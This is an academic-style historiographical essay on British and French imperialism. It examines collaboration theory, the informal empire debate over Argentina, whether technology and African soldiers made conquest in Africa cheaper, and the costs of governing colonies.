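In 1961 Robinson and Gallagher, with Alice Denny, expanded the argument into a book, *Africa and the Victorians: The Official Mind of Imperialism*. The "official mind" is that of the ministers and officials whose calculations the book follows. According to Attard, the book attributes expansion mostly to private traders, investors and missionaries. The state had no special interest in acquiring territory, but it used its power to open markets, which local partners were then supposed to keep open. On this account, the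 officials who decided whether to annex territory also had to find the money for it.

In a 1972 essay, Robinson argued that empire depended on collaborating elites, the local rulers or merchants whose cooperation made foreign influence or rule cheap. These elites had to keep one bargain with the Europeans, promising order, trade or debt payments in return for loans, arms and protection, and another with their own people, whom they had to persuade to live with the consequences. The more the Europeans demanded, the harder the second bargain was to keep, which is how the khedive failed.

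The theory also explains why some regions needed so little supervision. Robinson called the white colonist "the ideal, prefabricated collaborator", because settlers already wanted British markets, capital and laws. Gallagher and Robinson had earlier described self-government in Canada and the other settler colonies as a shift from direct to indirect control. Britain relaxed its control where economic dependence and goodwill would keep a colony close, and kept full responsibility where a colony couldn't pay for its own internal security or faced a foreign threat. Several later historians doubted that this account fit the settlers, who thought of themselves as British and had mostly agreed to belong to the empire.

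Formal empire relied on collaborators too, as Attard notes. A governor with a few hundred officials needs chiefs, clerks and tax collectors as much as a consul needs a friendly king. If an elite loses its authority, both informal control and formal rule become more expensive, and it isn't obvious which cost rises more. Annexation makes sense only if the invader can find or create new partners after the conquest. In Egypt the British still relied on the old elite after it had failed them, keeping the khedive on his throne and governing through his ministers.

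### Was there an informal empire?

Oliver MacDonagh made the first major objection in *The Anti-Imperialism of Free Trade* (1962). He argued that the committed free traders opposed empire, so the phrase "imperialism of free trade" is misleading. Richard Cobden, who led the campaign against Britain's tariffs on grain, is the obvious example. Liberty Fund (2015) quotes an 1837 letter in which he proposed giving Gibraltar to Spain in exchange for a commercial treaty, demolishing Malta's fortifications, and making the island a free port governed by its own people.

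Cobden was sincere, but Lord Palmerston ran the Foreign Office for much of the period, and he was quite willing to use the navy to support trade. Britain kept Gibraltar and Malta. It did give the Ionian Islands, another of Cobden's targets, to Greece in 1864, so Gallagher and Robinson exaggerate when they ask why Britain kept "all" its colonies. MacDonagh's objection damages the phrase "imperialism of free trade" much more than the claim about policy.

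D. C. M. Platt, a historian of Latin America, challenged the evidence. From 1968 he argued that mid-Victorian governments were reluctant to intervene on behalf of merchants and bondholders, and that the Foreign Office avoided involvement in their business. He also doubted that there was much business to protect. In their reply, *D. C. M. Platt* (1980), Stanley and Barbara Stein quote his conclusion that Spanish America spent its first half-century of independence "outside the currents of world trade and finance".

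Platt seems to have won the argument about the early period. Hopkins (1994), in *Informal Empire in Argentina*, accepts that the 1953 article overstated British influence there before about 1870, although he defends the general idea. This is a serious concession because Gallagher and Robinson called the mid-Victorian years the decisive stage of British expansion. They can still cite India, Lagos and the treaty ports of China. A foreign secretary who turned away an angry bondholder may also have done so because he thought the local government was doing well enough without British intervention.

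The argument about the years after 1870 has centred on Argentina. Andrew Thompson concluded in 1992 that Britain's informal empire there was essentially a myth. As Hopkins summarises it, Thompson argued that Britain had no monopoly of trade or finance, that Argentines negotiated the terms of their export boom and gained from it, and that the landed elite acted in its own interests.

Hopkins replies that most of this is true but irrelevant. The theory of collaboration requires local elites to act in their own interests, since that is why they cooperate. On bargaining, he borrows the political economist Susan Strange's distinction between relational power, which one party uses against another in a particular negotiation, and structural power, which is the ability to set the rules and the range of choices within which everybody negotiates. Argentina bargained well over details, but London controlled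 the credit Argentina needed and so largely decided what they could bargain about.

Hopkins's test case is the Baring crisis of 1890, named after the London bank that had lent heavily to Argentina. The crisis threatened the funding of Argentina's foreign debt, and the two sides reached a settlement only in 1893. Argentina then resumed full interest payments in 1897, a year early, returned to the gold standard in 1899, and sold parts of its state railways to mainly British companies. Argentina was the more dependent partner. In 1913 Britain accounted for about 28 percent of Argentina's foreign trade, and Argentina for less than 5 percent of Britain's. Hopkins remarks that people in Buenos Aires feared British intervention in the 1890s, while nobody in London worried about what Argentina might do to the City.

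This argument is convincing about inequality but less convincing about control by the British state. A borrower with only one possible lender will usually follow the lender's rules, whether or not the lender's government has a policy on them. Hopkins himself prefers the term "informal imperialism", meaning a process that erodes parts of a country's sovereignty, and leaves open whether it went far enough in Argentina for the result to be called an empire.

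He also accuses Thompson of confusing two theories. Dependency theory holds that trade with richer economies distorted or blocked the development of poorer ones. Britain could have dominated Argentina and still left it better off, so evidence that Argentines prospered counts against dependency theory but does little to refute Gallagher and Robinson. Besseghini (2025), in *El teórico, el artista y las flores de papel*, describes two successive debates behind this confusion. Robinson and Gallagher were responding to the end of the British Empire and the rise of American power, while Platt was responding to revolutionary Latin America and the dependency theorists.

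John Darwin's *Imperialism and the Victorians* (1997) bears more directly on whether aims were constant. It keeps the distinction between formal and informal imperialism but, as Attard reports, denies that informality was a policy. Informal control was the most influence Victorian governments could exert in such places "rather than the most they wanted to". If this is right, governments often accepted informal control as second best and had a latent motive to seek more. A fall in the cost of conquest could then lead straight to annexation, even where the local ruler was cooperating. Argentina offers some support, because informal influence there followed a failed conquest. British troops seized Buenos Aires in 1806, and local forces drove them out within weeks.

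Britain sometimes declined territory that it could probably have taken, which counts against Darwin's view. In 1884, for example, it decided to let others have much of West Africa. "Informal if possible" probably describes a preference in some regions and a limit in others.

Attard argues that the underlying problem is using one word, "empire", for everything from conquest to bank loans. The historian Keith Hancock had warned before 1953 that economic empire was "only empire by metaphor", and by 1974 Gallagher himself was speaking of a British "world system". Even Thompson later conceded that the idea was still worth debating. The comparison of costs can be made without the word, because it requires only that Britain could often get what it wanted without governing and that the cost of doing so varied.

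### Does "necessary" explain anything?

If a historian infers from every annexation that informal methods had failed, and from every territory Britain did not annex that they had worked, the formula would fit any pattern of annexation. It therefore could not explain why Britain annexed some territories and not others.

The six conditions avoid this problem because a historian can check them without knowing what happened next. They account well for Argentina after 1870, where the government functioned, the elite cooperated and the United States discouraged European intervention. They also account well for Egypt. Oudh, in northern India, is harder to explain. Its king was a longstanding ally of the East India Company, and his army didn't resist when the Company annexed the kingdom in 1856 on the ground that he governed badly. It is hard to see which British interest informal control had failed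 to protect.

Gallagher and Robinson suggest a different reason for ruling India when they note that government there could extract opium, salt and other valuable goods through taxes and monopolies. A treaty of friendship would not have brought in that revenue. Where formal rule was this profitable, Britain had a reason to annex even if informal control was working, so "necessary" does not accurately describe annexation in such cases.

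The article also doesn't rank these conditions, so it is unclear which should prevail if a territory is poor but has a cooperative ruler and a French expedition on its border. Nor is it precise about what annexation had to be necessary for. It describes Britain's aim as security for British enterprise, "whether commercial, or philanthropic or simply strategic", and almost any annexation would serve one of these. In practice, somebody had to persuade ministers that a particular place was worth annexing. *Victorian Origins*, the opening chapter of Darwin's book *The Empire Project*, describes how British settlers and traders overseas cultivated the press and a friendly lobby in London, and names Cecil Rhodes as the most accomplished at this after 1880. Ministers therefore saw annexation as necessary partly because people who stood to gain from it had campaigned for it.

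Even a clear failure of informal control did not always lead to annexation. In the 1840s Britain faced an uncooperative ruler and a closed river in Argentina, and intervened repeatedly without ever trying to govern the country. In 1882 it faced a revolt in Egypt and ended up governing the country. The stakes were higher in Egypt because it had the canal and France was a more pressing rival there. An invasion may also have been easier by then. The formula can't separate these explanations, because it covers when Britain would want to replace informal control but not what doing so would require.

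## Did technology make conquest in Africa cheaper?

A government that wanted to replace informal control with formal rule usually needed an army that could reach the place, survive there and win. Daniel Headrick argued in a 1979 article, "The Tools of Imperialism", and a 1981 book, *The Tools of Empire*, that industrial tools made all of this cheaper. The evidence supports him much better on guns than on medicine. It also suggests that Europeans saved money by hiring Africans to do most of the fighting, which had little to do with technology.

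### Headrick's argument

According to a reader's summary for the bookseller Menrva Books, Headrick argues that technology reduced the money and lives that expansion required, and opened up regions far from any coast. A government with only a mild interest in territory could now afford conquest, as could a chartered company or an ambitious officer with a few hundred men, whereas previously only a state that badly wanted territory would have paid for it. *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of the 1979 article, emphasises that small European forces beat huge armies and then controlled vast areas.

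The tools came into use over about sixty years. The two firearms reduced the same cost, and each of the other tools reduced a different cost.

| Tool | Cost it reduced | Effective use in Africa |
|---|---|---|
| River steamer | Moving men, guns and supplies inland | 1830s, although most early crews died |
| Quinine | Deaths from malaria | 1840s and 1850s, but patchy until after 1900 |
| Breech-loading rifle | Soldiers needed to win, and losses in battle | Early 1870s |
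| Machine gun | Soldiers needed to win, and losses in battle | Around 1890 |
| Telegraph | Delay in sending orders and reinforcements | 1880s |

European sailing ships were too awkward for rivers, which is one reason the Portuguese and others stayed on the coast, according to Saylor Academy's *Facilitating Imperialism through Advanced Technologies*. Steamers solved that problem. Another course text, *Technology and Imperialism*, says they performed admirably on British commercial and missionary ventures in Africa around the 1830s, but malaria soon killed most of the British on board. Quinine, which French chemists had isolated from cinchona bark in 1820, was meant to prevent such deaths. In 1854 the crew of the steamer *Pleiad* took it daily on a voyage up the Niger, and nobody died.

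Firearms changed later and faster. In the 1830s British soldiers still carried a musket much like the one used at Blenheim in 1704. Rifling and better bullets then improved range and accuracy, and breech-loaders let a soldier reload quickly while lying down. Hiram Maxim built his machine gun in 1884.

If an invasion needed transport, medicine and firepower together, the breech-loader was the last of the three to arrive, a few years before the partition began. This timing fits Headrick's argument. The Maxim gun fits less well, because France had decided to push inland from Senegal and Britain had occupied Egypt before it existed. It can help explain why the wars of the 1890s were so one-sided, but not why governments started claiming territory.

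### Did soldiers stop dying of disease?

Of every 1,000 Europeans who arrived on the West African coast in the later eighteenth century, usually between 300 and 700 died within a year, according to the historian Philip Curtin's *The White Man's Grave* (1961). Death rates were no lower in the early nineteenth century. Fevers killed 41 percent of the British soldiers in Sierra Leone each year between 1816 and 1837, compared with 0.2 percent of the African troops there, according to a review of Curtin's later work, *Disease and Empire by Philip D. Curtin (Book Review)* (2021).

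The economic historian Bouda Etemad, in *Costs of the second European expansion (18th-20th centuries)*, measures the human cost to Europeans with what he calls the transfer cost, the death rate of European soldiers in a colony divided by the death rate of soldiers in barracks at home. In the 1830s it was about 8 for French soldiers in West Africa. For British soldiers it was nearly 5 in Bengal and 30 on the West African coast. By the eve of the First World War it had dropped to 2 or 3 across colonial Asia and Africa. Since soldiers at home were also living longer, the fall in the ratio understates the improvement. If the home death rate halved while the ratio went from 30 to 3, the death rate in the colony would have fallen by 95 percent. (The measure covers only European soldiers. It leaves out African soldiers and porters, and the people they were fighting.)

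So being stationed in the tropics did become much safer, but the largest improvement came before most of the conquest of Africa. In *Relocation Costs in the Late Nineteenth Century*, a chapter of another of his books, Curtin found the largest drop between 1837–46 and 1859–68, when yearly deaths per thousand soldiers fell by 61 in Algeria, 45 in Jamaica and 31 in India, none of which is in tropical Africa. Death rates fell by 2.5 to 4.5 percent a year over those decades, but by only 0.9 to 1.6 percent a year from the 1860s to the 1890s, when the greatest gains were in Europe. Curtin cautions that the early figures for India and Algeria compare years of war with years of relative peace, though he thinks the drop would still be the largest if it were half the size.

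The falling-cost explanation could still be right despite the twenty-year gap between the improvement in health and the partition. Governments may have been slow to respond, or they may also have needed better guns without realizing it. But the gap does mean that health was improving rather slowly when Europeans rushed inland.

There is a worse problem for the medical half of the argument. Curtin (1998), in *Disease and Empire*, found that European soldiers' death rates fell by nearly 90 percent between 1815 and 1914, but that the fall applied mainly to soldiers in barracks. Soldiers on campaign, especially in the tropics, went on dying of disease at rates as high as ever. A minister deciding whether to invade somewhere should care about the campaign rate, and it shows no steady trend:

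- The British force that marched to Magdala in Ethiopia in 1868 had a lower death rate from disease than the one that marched to Kumasi, the Asante capital, in 1873–74.
- The force that set out to rescue General Gordon at Khartoum and arrived too late, in 1885, had twice the Kumasi rate.
- The Mashonaland campaign of 1896, in what is now Zimbabwe, had the lowest rate of any major British overseas campaign up to that time.

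### Cohen's objection

The historian William Cohen argued in *Malaria and French Imperialism* (1983) that the French case contradicts the usual account, in which Europeans controlled malaria before they conquered Africa. The French used surprisingly little quinine even into the twentieth century, and their soldiers kept dying, yet their empire expanded steadily. On one expedition in the western Sudan (now mostly Mali), the death rate among the French was 280 per thousand, barely below the range for newcomers to the coast a century earlier.

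Large doses of quinine caused vomiting, ringing ears and disturbed vision, which helps explain why soldiers avoided it. Etemad adds that doctors didn't know the right dose or how often to give it, and recommended it as a cure when it should have been used for prevention. In 1902 the École Coloniale, which trained French colonial administrators, was still teaching that malaria came from bad air.

Cohen thinks conquest lowered European death rates, whereas the usual story is that lower death rates made conquest easier. As the French conquered territory, they recruited Africans there and sent them to conquer more, so fewer Europeans fought and fewer died. After the fighting stopped, communications and living conditions improved. The death rates he cites fell sharply after conquest, from 77 per thousand in Algeria in 1837–47 to 11 in 1892, from 61 in Tunisia in 1881 to 12 in 1892, and from 115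 in Cochinchina (southern Vietnam) in 1861 to 29 in 1892. Curtin came to a similar view, that tropical medicine gained far more from the conquest of Africa than it contributed to the conquest.

This seems right about quinine and the French, but it leaves open whether conquest became cheaper, because the number of deaths can fall even if the death rate doesn't. Suppose a column of 1,000 Europeans loses 280 to disease. If the commander replaces 800 of them with African recruits and the European death rate stays the same, only 56 Europeans die. European deaths fall by four-fifths without any medical progress. Some of the African recruits die too, though fewer of malaria, because adults who survived it as children have partial immunity. Their deaths presumably also counted for less in Paris. Cohen therefore gives a different reason why conquest became cheaper, one that is compatible with constant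 aims.

Medicine could still make conquest cheaper for an army that took it seriously. In 1898 the head of the British Army Medical Department compared eighteen British expeditions since 1860 with eighteen French ones in similar climates. He found that the French had lost a little over four times as many men to disease, relative to their strength. He was speaking at the annual dinner of British army doctors, and *The Best in the World* (1898), which reports the speech, is an article celebrating them, so the figure may be biased in Britain's favour. If it is roughly right, the heavier losses apparently did little to hold France back, since Britain and France partitioned West Africa in the same years and France took the larger share of the land.

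### Cheaper soldiers

Using African soldiers also saved money. By Etemad's figures, a Senegalese rifleman cost about 25 percent less than a French soldier in the 1870s and about 50 percent less by the end of the century. On the eve of the First World War, the rifleman cost 500 francs and the French soldier 1,137. By then locally recruited men made up about 70 percent of the European powers' colonial armies. General Charles Mangin, who campaigned for France to use more African troops, boasted that the only unit from France in its African possessions was a battalion of 450 men in Dakar. There were about 12,500 African soldiers.

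Etemad warns against imagining the conquests as quick, and thinks colonisers recruited local soldiers because they knew the wars would be long and costly. In Algeria, which France hoped to settle with Europeans, it instead used an army that was more than 90 percent French. Many of those troops died, and disease caused 80 to 90 percent of the deaths.

None of this was new technology. The Portuguese were recruiting a "black army" in Angola in the sixteenth century, and France made the Senegalese riflemen a regular corps in 1857. The most striking case is India, which accounted for most of the growth in the number of people under colonial rule worldwide, from about 25 million in 1760 to over 200 million in 1830. This growth came before Europeans had steam gunboats, preventive quinine or breech-loaders. By the middle of the nineteenth century, nine-tenths of the soldiers in the British forces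 in India were Indian. Headrick accepts the point about India, and in *Imperialism and Technology* he attributes the British conquest to tactics and organisation rather than weapons.

Money is probably part of the reason the same method had not worked in Africa by 1830. The British taxed each part of India as they took it and used the revenue to recruit soldiers for the next war. The European forts on the West African coast had no tax base comparable to Bengal's. A commander there could not pay for a huge army but might manage to pay for a few hundred men, and with breech-loading rifles a few hundred men were enough to win a battle. On this reading, local recruitment made each soldier cheaper, and rifles meant an invasion needed fewer of them.

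### Two campaigns

The Sudan campaign of 1896–98 shows how cheap conquest could be. An Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener invaded the Mahdist state, an Islamic state whose founder had driven the Egyptians out of the Sudan in the 1880s. Winston Churchill, in *The River War*, his history of the campaign, in which he served as a cavalry officer, gives the accounts in Egyptian pounds, each worth £1 0s. 6d.:

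| Item | Cost (£E) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | 1,181,372 | 50% |
| Military expenditure | 996,223 | 42% |
| Gunboats | 154,934 | 7% |
| Telegraph | 21,825 | 1% |
| Total | 2,354,354 | 100% |

An army of 25,000, including 8,000 British soldiers, beat an enemy that started with more than 80,000 men, at a cost of about £2.4 million. At the battle of Omdurman, in September 1898, it killed more than 9,000 of them in about five hours. Churchill called his own side's losses "insignificant".

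The military item covers transport, supplies, ammunition, worn-out uniforms and the soldiers' extra pay. It seems to leave out their ordinary pay, which they would have drawn in barracks anyway. Churchill would count only this item as the price of the war, since Egypt kept the railway, the steamers and the telegraph. That understates the cost, because Kitchener's army needed the railway to get there. Still, interest at 3 percent on the full cost would come to only about £72,000 a year. Britain contributed £800,000, or £24,000 a year on the same terms, and Egypt paid the rest.

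The battle was also closer than it looks from the totals. An enemy that outnumbered Hector MacDonald's brigade seven to one attacked it from two directions, one after the other. The brigade lost over 120 men killed or wounded in twenty minutes, and at the worst point it had barely three rounds left per man. Churchill thought its position would have been almost hopeless if the two attacks had come at the same time. Rifles and Maxim guns made a victory with few losses likely, but it still depended on the timing of the enemy's attacks.

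In Madagascar, by contrast, the French won the battles but lost a large part of their army to disease. About 15,000 soldiers and 6,000 porters landed in 1895 to conquer the Merina kingdom, which ruled much of the island. They took the capital by the end of September. The usual count is 25 French deaths in combat and about 6,000 from disease. *The Best in the World* reports 7 killed in action and 4,189 dead of disease, or 30 percent of the force. Counts may differ partly because some include the porters. By either count, disease killed hundreds of times as many as the enemy did.

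Most of these deaths were avoidable. According to the British medical chief's 1898 speech, the French commander left his medical and sanitary equipment at the base although his doctors protested. Only about 5 percent of officers died. In the last British expedition against Asante, in a climate the speech described as just as deadly, the death rate was 4 percent. France could have conquered Madagascar with far fewer deaths by using the medical knowledge available in 1895, but it succeeded without doing so.

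Todd (2024), in *L'empire bon marché, une excellente affaire*, discusses the economist Denis Cogneau's estimate that France's whole empire cost the state about 0.5 percent of national income between 1833 and 1939, after subtracting colonial tax revenue. Before 1914, this was about 5 percent of public spending. The estimate combines conquest with the later cost of governing, and Todd wonders how much of the navy it includes. Because it is an average over a century, it can't show that conquest became cheaper. But it suggests that the cost was seldom high enough to stop a French government that wanted to conquer territory.

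### Winning and holding

Kitchener's accounts look less impressive if one includes the war after Omdurman. The Khalifa, the Mahdist ruler, escaped, and Anglo-Egyptian forces did not find and kill him until November 1899. Meanwhile one of his commanders, Ahmed Fedil, was raiding villages along the Blue Nile. A column of 460 men had marched south from Omdurman to restore Egyptian authority in the region. Within a month of the column's arrival at its post on the river, 420 of the men were unfit for duty, mostly from malaria, and ten had died.

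When the two sides finally fought, on an island in the river in December 1898, the Mahdists were behind sandhills with rifles, and the Sudanese troops under British command had to cross open shingle to reach them. The attackers won, but they had 41 killed and 145 wounded, and the battalion that led the assault lost more than a quarter of its men. Churchill writes that the attackers dropped "just like the Dervishes at Omdurman". The new rifles gave an enormous advantage to whichever side stood still and fired. Headrick noted in 1979 that African and Asian armies usually attacked, which was a major reason for their defeats, while some early guerrillas were remarkably hard to put down.

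Madagascar followed the same pattern on a larger scale. A rebellion broke out within months of the capital's fall and threatened the city in 1896. The French suppressed most of it by 1897, though clashes continued until 1903. Steamers and machine guns did little to reduce the cost of chasing small bands through forest, and governing afterward was a separate expense.

Headrick gave these limits much more weight in *Power over Peoples* (2010). He kept his claim about the nineteenth century but also considered the environments where armies fought and how people resisted them. He concluded that "power over people is often ephemeral", even when power over nature lasts. A review in Connections describes the two books as complementary and emphasizes that a technical lead brings diminishing returns and that opponents can often copy it. Europeans tried to keep the new guns from Africans and Asians,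 but by about 1900 many non-Western peoples were acquiring similar weapons and learning similar tactics.

Britain needed more than half a million men to defeat the Boer republics of southern Africa in the war of 1899 to 1902, although the Boers never had more than 50,000 in the field. The Boers had modern rifles, so Britain lacked its usual lead in weapons. In the terms of Gartzke and Rohner's model, the British army was at least as effective as it had been at Omdurman, but the defenders were effective too. Cheap conquest in Africa depended on a gap in weapons that was widest for perhaps thirty years.

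### Which costs fell in time, and who noticed?

The cost of winning a battle fell early enough to help explain the partition. Breech-loaders were in use by the early 1870s, and most annexations came after 1880. At least in French territory, the supply of cheap African soldiers was also growing, though this was partly a result of earlier conquests. A fall in European deaths from disease is a poor explanation, because most of the decline had happened by the 1860s, in garrisons, and deaths on campaign had not fallen reliably even by 1895.

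The harm that technology reduced also had to matter to the people deciding. Curtin argues that disease deaths on campaign rarely came to public notice, and that when they did, politicians could blame the medical department. Defeat did hurt them. Gladstone, for example, lost office in 1885 after the failure to rescue Gordon. If ministers hardly counted deaths from disease, a fall in those deaths could not have changed many minds, but a rifle that made defeat less likely reduced a risk they took very seriously.

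It is harder to establish whether they knew that this cost had fallen. Many people believed in the guns by around 1900, when their effectiveness was hard to miss. *Book Review 388* (2017), a review of *The Tools of Empire*, cites the American writer Richard Harding Davis, who liked the phrase "Civilize 'em with a Krag", after the rifle that the US Army used in the Philippines. But in 1888 Lord Salisbury still expected "tremendous sacrifices" in Nyasaland. Even War Office officials, who were best placed to know what a colonial war would cost, overestimated Kitchener's spending in the Sudan by £300,000.

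Armies applied medical knowledge unevenly. Orders for the 1874 march on Kumasi required troops to take preventive quinine and to boil and filter their water. Curtin found that most later expeditions followed such rules less carefully. The officers who planned the Madagascar expedition, for example, could have read about these precautions twenty years earlier. Curtin blames ordinary inefficiency and military training that rewarded boldness over hygiene.

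Many governments, then, probably learned how cheap conquest had become by watching their own officers and their rivals do it. This would help explain why annexations clustered some years after the rifles arrived. It would also make it hard to separate the effect of falling costs from the effect of governments copying one another.

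## Did governing colonies become cheaper?

Kitchener's conquest of the Sudan cost about £2.4 million. Between 1894 and March 1901, Britain paid almost as much, £2.3 million, in grants to four other protectorates in East and Central Africa, according to figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1901). Britain also spent £4 million on a railway there. Officials, police, garrisons and transport cost money every year after a war ends, so annexation made sense only if a government expected to afford them or to get somebody else to pay.

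In most of tropical Africa, European governments kept their costs low by governing very little and making Africans pay for most of the administration. These low costs could make annexation seem worthwhile to ministers, but only if they expected them before annexing.

### Few officials, many chiefs

*Endogenous Colonial Institutions* (Frankema and van Waijenburg, 2013) reports that salaries took between half and two-thirds of colonial budgets before 1940. The obvious way to save money was therefore to employ fewer people. *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’* (Richens, 2009) counts barely 3,000 European administrators for nearly 90 million Africans, based on staff lists for British, French and Belgian colonies in the late 1930s. The count covers the officers who ran provinces and districts, but excludes doctors, engineers and the central offices in the capitals.

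| British colony | Africans per administrator | French colony | Africans per administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 18,697 | French Congo | 5,843 |
| Nyasaland | 31,401 | Senegal | 14,842 |
| Gold Coast | 39,219 | Côte d'Ivoire | 22,089 |
| Uganda | 44,086 | Upper Volta | 83,070 |
| Nigeria | 56,428 | Niger | 203,076 |
| All British | 37,374 | All French | 25,209 |

The phrase "thin white line" comes from the historian Anthony Kirk-Greene, and Richens corrects two of the figures he used. The often-repeated ratio of 35,000 Africans per administrator in the Belgian Congo leaves out 412 European agents, who took censuses and supervised public works. Including them lowers it to about 15,000. For Nigeria in 1920, Kirk-Greene gave 331 administrators, but Richens found 265 in the official list. To explain how so few men could govern so many, Kirk-Greene stressed the district officer's confidence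 and competence, while Richens credits the chiefs and other Africans who did most of the work, as the theory of collaboration would predict.

The averages suggest that France governed more closely than Britain, and French officials treated chiefs as subordinates, while British officials claimed only to advise them. But Niger and the French Congo differed far more than the two empires' averages did. In 1902 the French officer Hubert Lyautey recommended leaving police, justice and even tax collection to the existing chiefs. After conquering West Africa, the French also tolerated slavery there because they needed African elites to accept their rule. This helped keep government cheap, but it harmed enslaved people in ways that no budget recorded.

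### Taxes and the rule that colonies should pay their way

*Taxing colonial Africa* (Gardner 2012) describes making colonies financially self-sufficient as one of several strategies Britain used to lower the cost of expansion to its Treasury. France expected much the same of its colonies. *Metropolitan Blueprints of Colonial Taxation?* (Frankema and van Waijenburg 2014) reports that taxpayers in both countries were supposed to pay for little beyond military protection, and that Britain's African colonies shared even the cost of standing armies in their regions. The low cost of African soldiers therefore saved money for colonial governments as well as for invasions.

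The rule was easiest to follow on the coast, because a few customs officers at a port could tax a whole region's trade without anyone governing the region. Britain tried a hut tax on the Gold Coast in 1851 and dropped it ten years later because it raised too little. Customs duties soon raised more. Southern Nigeria had no direct taxes until after the First World War. Inland, where there was less trade, officials had to collect money from households or make people work without pay.

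Even so, colonial governments raised very little revenue. In *Colonial taxation and government spending in British Africa, 1880-1940*, Frankema (2010) calculated that Nigeria, Nyasaland and Uganda never collected more than £0.30 per head in 1913 prices, while New Zealand's government had £10 to £14. Frankema also measured the average tax per person in days of an unskilled urban labourer's wages. Across the eight colonies he studied, this rose from 7.1 days in 1910 to 14.6 in 1938, when it was still only 5 days in Nigeria. He concludes that British governments in West Africa mostly minimised their effort, while those in East Africa tried harder to extract revenue.

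France had a harder problem, because much of its territory was poor and far from the sea. It grouped its colonies into two federations, French West Africa in 1904 and French Equatorial Africa in 1910, and used them to move revenue from the coast to the interior. Senegal's customs duties helped pay for Mauritania, which contributed none. This spared taxpayers in France, but most of the annexations it paid for had already happened.

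### What did taxpayers at home pay?

Governing French West Africa cost France very little. Huillery (2014), in *The Black Man's Burden*, found that the colony took an average of 0.29 percent of French public spending between 1844 and 1957, with 0.24 points going to the military and central administration and 0.05 to the colony's development. France supplied about 2 percent of the colony's revenue. In the 2009 version of the study, Huillery (2009) put subsidies at only 0.4 percent of local revenue and found that French officials alone absorbed 20 percent of local public spending. The two subsidy estimates differ by a factor of five, but under either one Africans paid for nearly everything, including the French officials.

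Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues (2024), in *Colonialism on the Cheap*, extended this work to almost the whole empire and measured costs against French GDP instead of public spending. Between 1833 and 1962 the empire cost France 1.3 percent of GDP, and 82 percent of that was military. A summary of the same study, DIAL's *Un empire à bas coût ?* (2026), puts West Africa's share at 0.09 percent of GDP, Equatorial Africa's at 0.04 percent and Madagascar's at 0.04 percent. (The 0.09 and Huillery's 0.29 have different denominators, so they do not contradict each other.)

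The totals by period are the best available evidence on whether governing became cheaper. The empire became more expensive relative to the French economy, costing 0.36 percent of GDP a year in 1833–69, 0.52 percent in 1870–1919 and 0.62 percent in 1920–39. But between the first period and the second, it grew from little more than Algeria to several times that size, while its cost as a share of GDP rose by less than half. Each new district cost much less than Algeria had, probably because France sent far fewer soldiers, settlers and officials there, not because the same kind of rule had become cheaper.

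Estimates of what the empire cost Britain depend heavily on how they count defence spending. As Cogneau and colleagues recount, Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback argued in 1986 that the empire imposed a high tax burden on the average Briton, mostly through military spending, for the benefit of the gentry and some London businessmen. Paul Kennedy and Avner Offer replied that Davis and Huttenback had overstated the cost of defending the empire. The same fleet protected Liverpool and Lagos, so any division of its cost between them is partly arbitrary. Britain would have paid for most of the fleet anyway, so a minister considering one more African territory needed to weigh only the extra expense, which was far smaller than the average burden that Davis and Huttenback calculated.

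A related problem is that the French military figures include spending on African soldiers who served in France's own wars, so some of this "cost of empire" went towards France's defence in Europe. Frankema and van Waijenburg avoid these questions by leaving out transfers to and from Europe, so their figures show how much a colony raised but not whether that covered the cost of governing it.

### The Royal Niger Company

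A government could also let a company govern a colony. A royal charter gave a private firm the right to administer a territory, and the firm paid for this out of local taxes and its own capital. The state could then keep rivals out without asking Parliament for money.

The trading firm that became the Royal Niger Company received its charter in 1886. The House of Commons' *Royal Niger Company. Papers with respect to revocation of the charter* lists treaties with local chiefs dated from 1884 to 1892. The company made the territory's inhabitants pay part of the cost of these treaties. In 1899 Michael Hicks Beach, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, explained in Hansard that the firm's spending before 1886 to secure political rights had become a debt payable from the territory's customs and other public revenues rather than the company's own assets.

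By then the government had agreed to buy the company out for £865,000, according to Hansard's *Second Reading*, and one member asked "how, in the name of wonder" anyone had arrived at that sum. In Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Bill*, one critic pointed out that the company had paid a steady 6 percent dividend for three years, yet its £10 shares had risen from £10 in 1897 to between £19 and £21 while it negotiated with the government. He also noted that a member of the government owned shares. Another critic called the deficit on the company's administrative account "bogus", since it had been paying dividends and building up reserves the whole time. He feared that Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company would demand similar treatment, at an eventual cost of £10 million.

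Spread over the thirteen years of the charter, the £865,000 buyout comes to about £67,000 a year. Uganda, which the government administered directly, received about £175,000 a year in grants between 1894 and 1901. On this rough comparison the company was cheap even after the buyout, though the Niger had more trade to tax and the British still had to conquer Sokoto afterwards. The charter's main advantage was that it postponed the expense. Hicks Beach recalled, in Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Consolidated Fund*, that when he was Colonial Secretary in 1880 nobody in government thought British interests in the region important. A government with so little interest in the Niger was unlikely to have spent £865,000 on it in 1886, but granting a charter cost it nothing.

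Companies that failed also left the government with their territory. The Imperial British East Africa Company ran short of money and surrendered its charter, property and rights in East Africa for £50,000. The government then had to fund the administration itself.

### Uganda and Sierra Leone

A minister told the Commons that grants to Uganda had come to £621,000 by March 1899 (Hansard). Two years later the total was £1,222,400, so Britain had spent almost as much in those two years as in the previous five. Low pay had kept down the cost of the protectorate's Sudanese garrison, but the soldiers, who were also often paid late, mutinied in 1897. The mutiny was probably part of the reason spending rose.

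The railway from the coast also overran its budget. Parliament approved £3 million for it in 1896, but by March 1901 it had taken £3,999,000 and still had not reached Lake Victoria. The other grants did not shrink quickly either. Uganda and the neighbouring East Africa Protectorate together received £265,000 in 1901–02 (Hansard, 1902) and £448,600 in 1902–03 (Hansard, 1903). In 1909–10 a grant from London still covered about 26 percent of the budget of what is now Kenya (Frankema and van Waijenburg, 2014). Uganda did better, and in 1908 an MP cited its progress towards solvency as a reason to turn future grants into loans, which the Treasury refused to promise (Hansard, 1908).

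Sierra Leone is the better-known case because the attempt to make the protectorate pay for itself led to a war. Britain had long governed Freetown and the land around it, and in 1896 it declared a protectorate over the interior. Governor Frederic Cardew planned to fund the new administration and its police with a tax of five shillings a year on most houses. Collection began in January 1898. Within weeks the Temne leader Bai Bureh was fighting the British in the north, and in April the Mende rebelled in the south. The fighting lasted most of the year. A royal commissioner, David Chalmers, blamed the tax and recommended abolishing it, but the government in London sided with Cardew and kept it.

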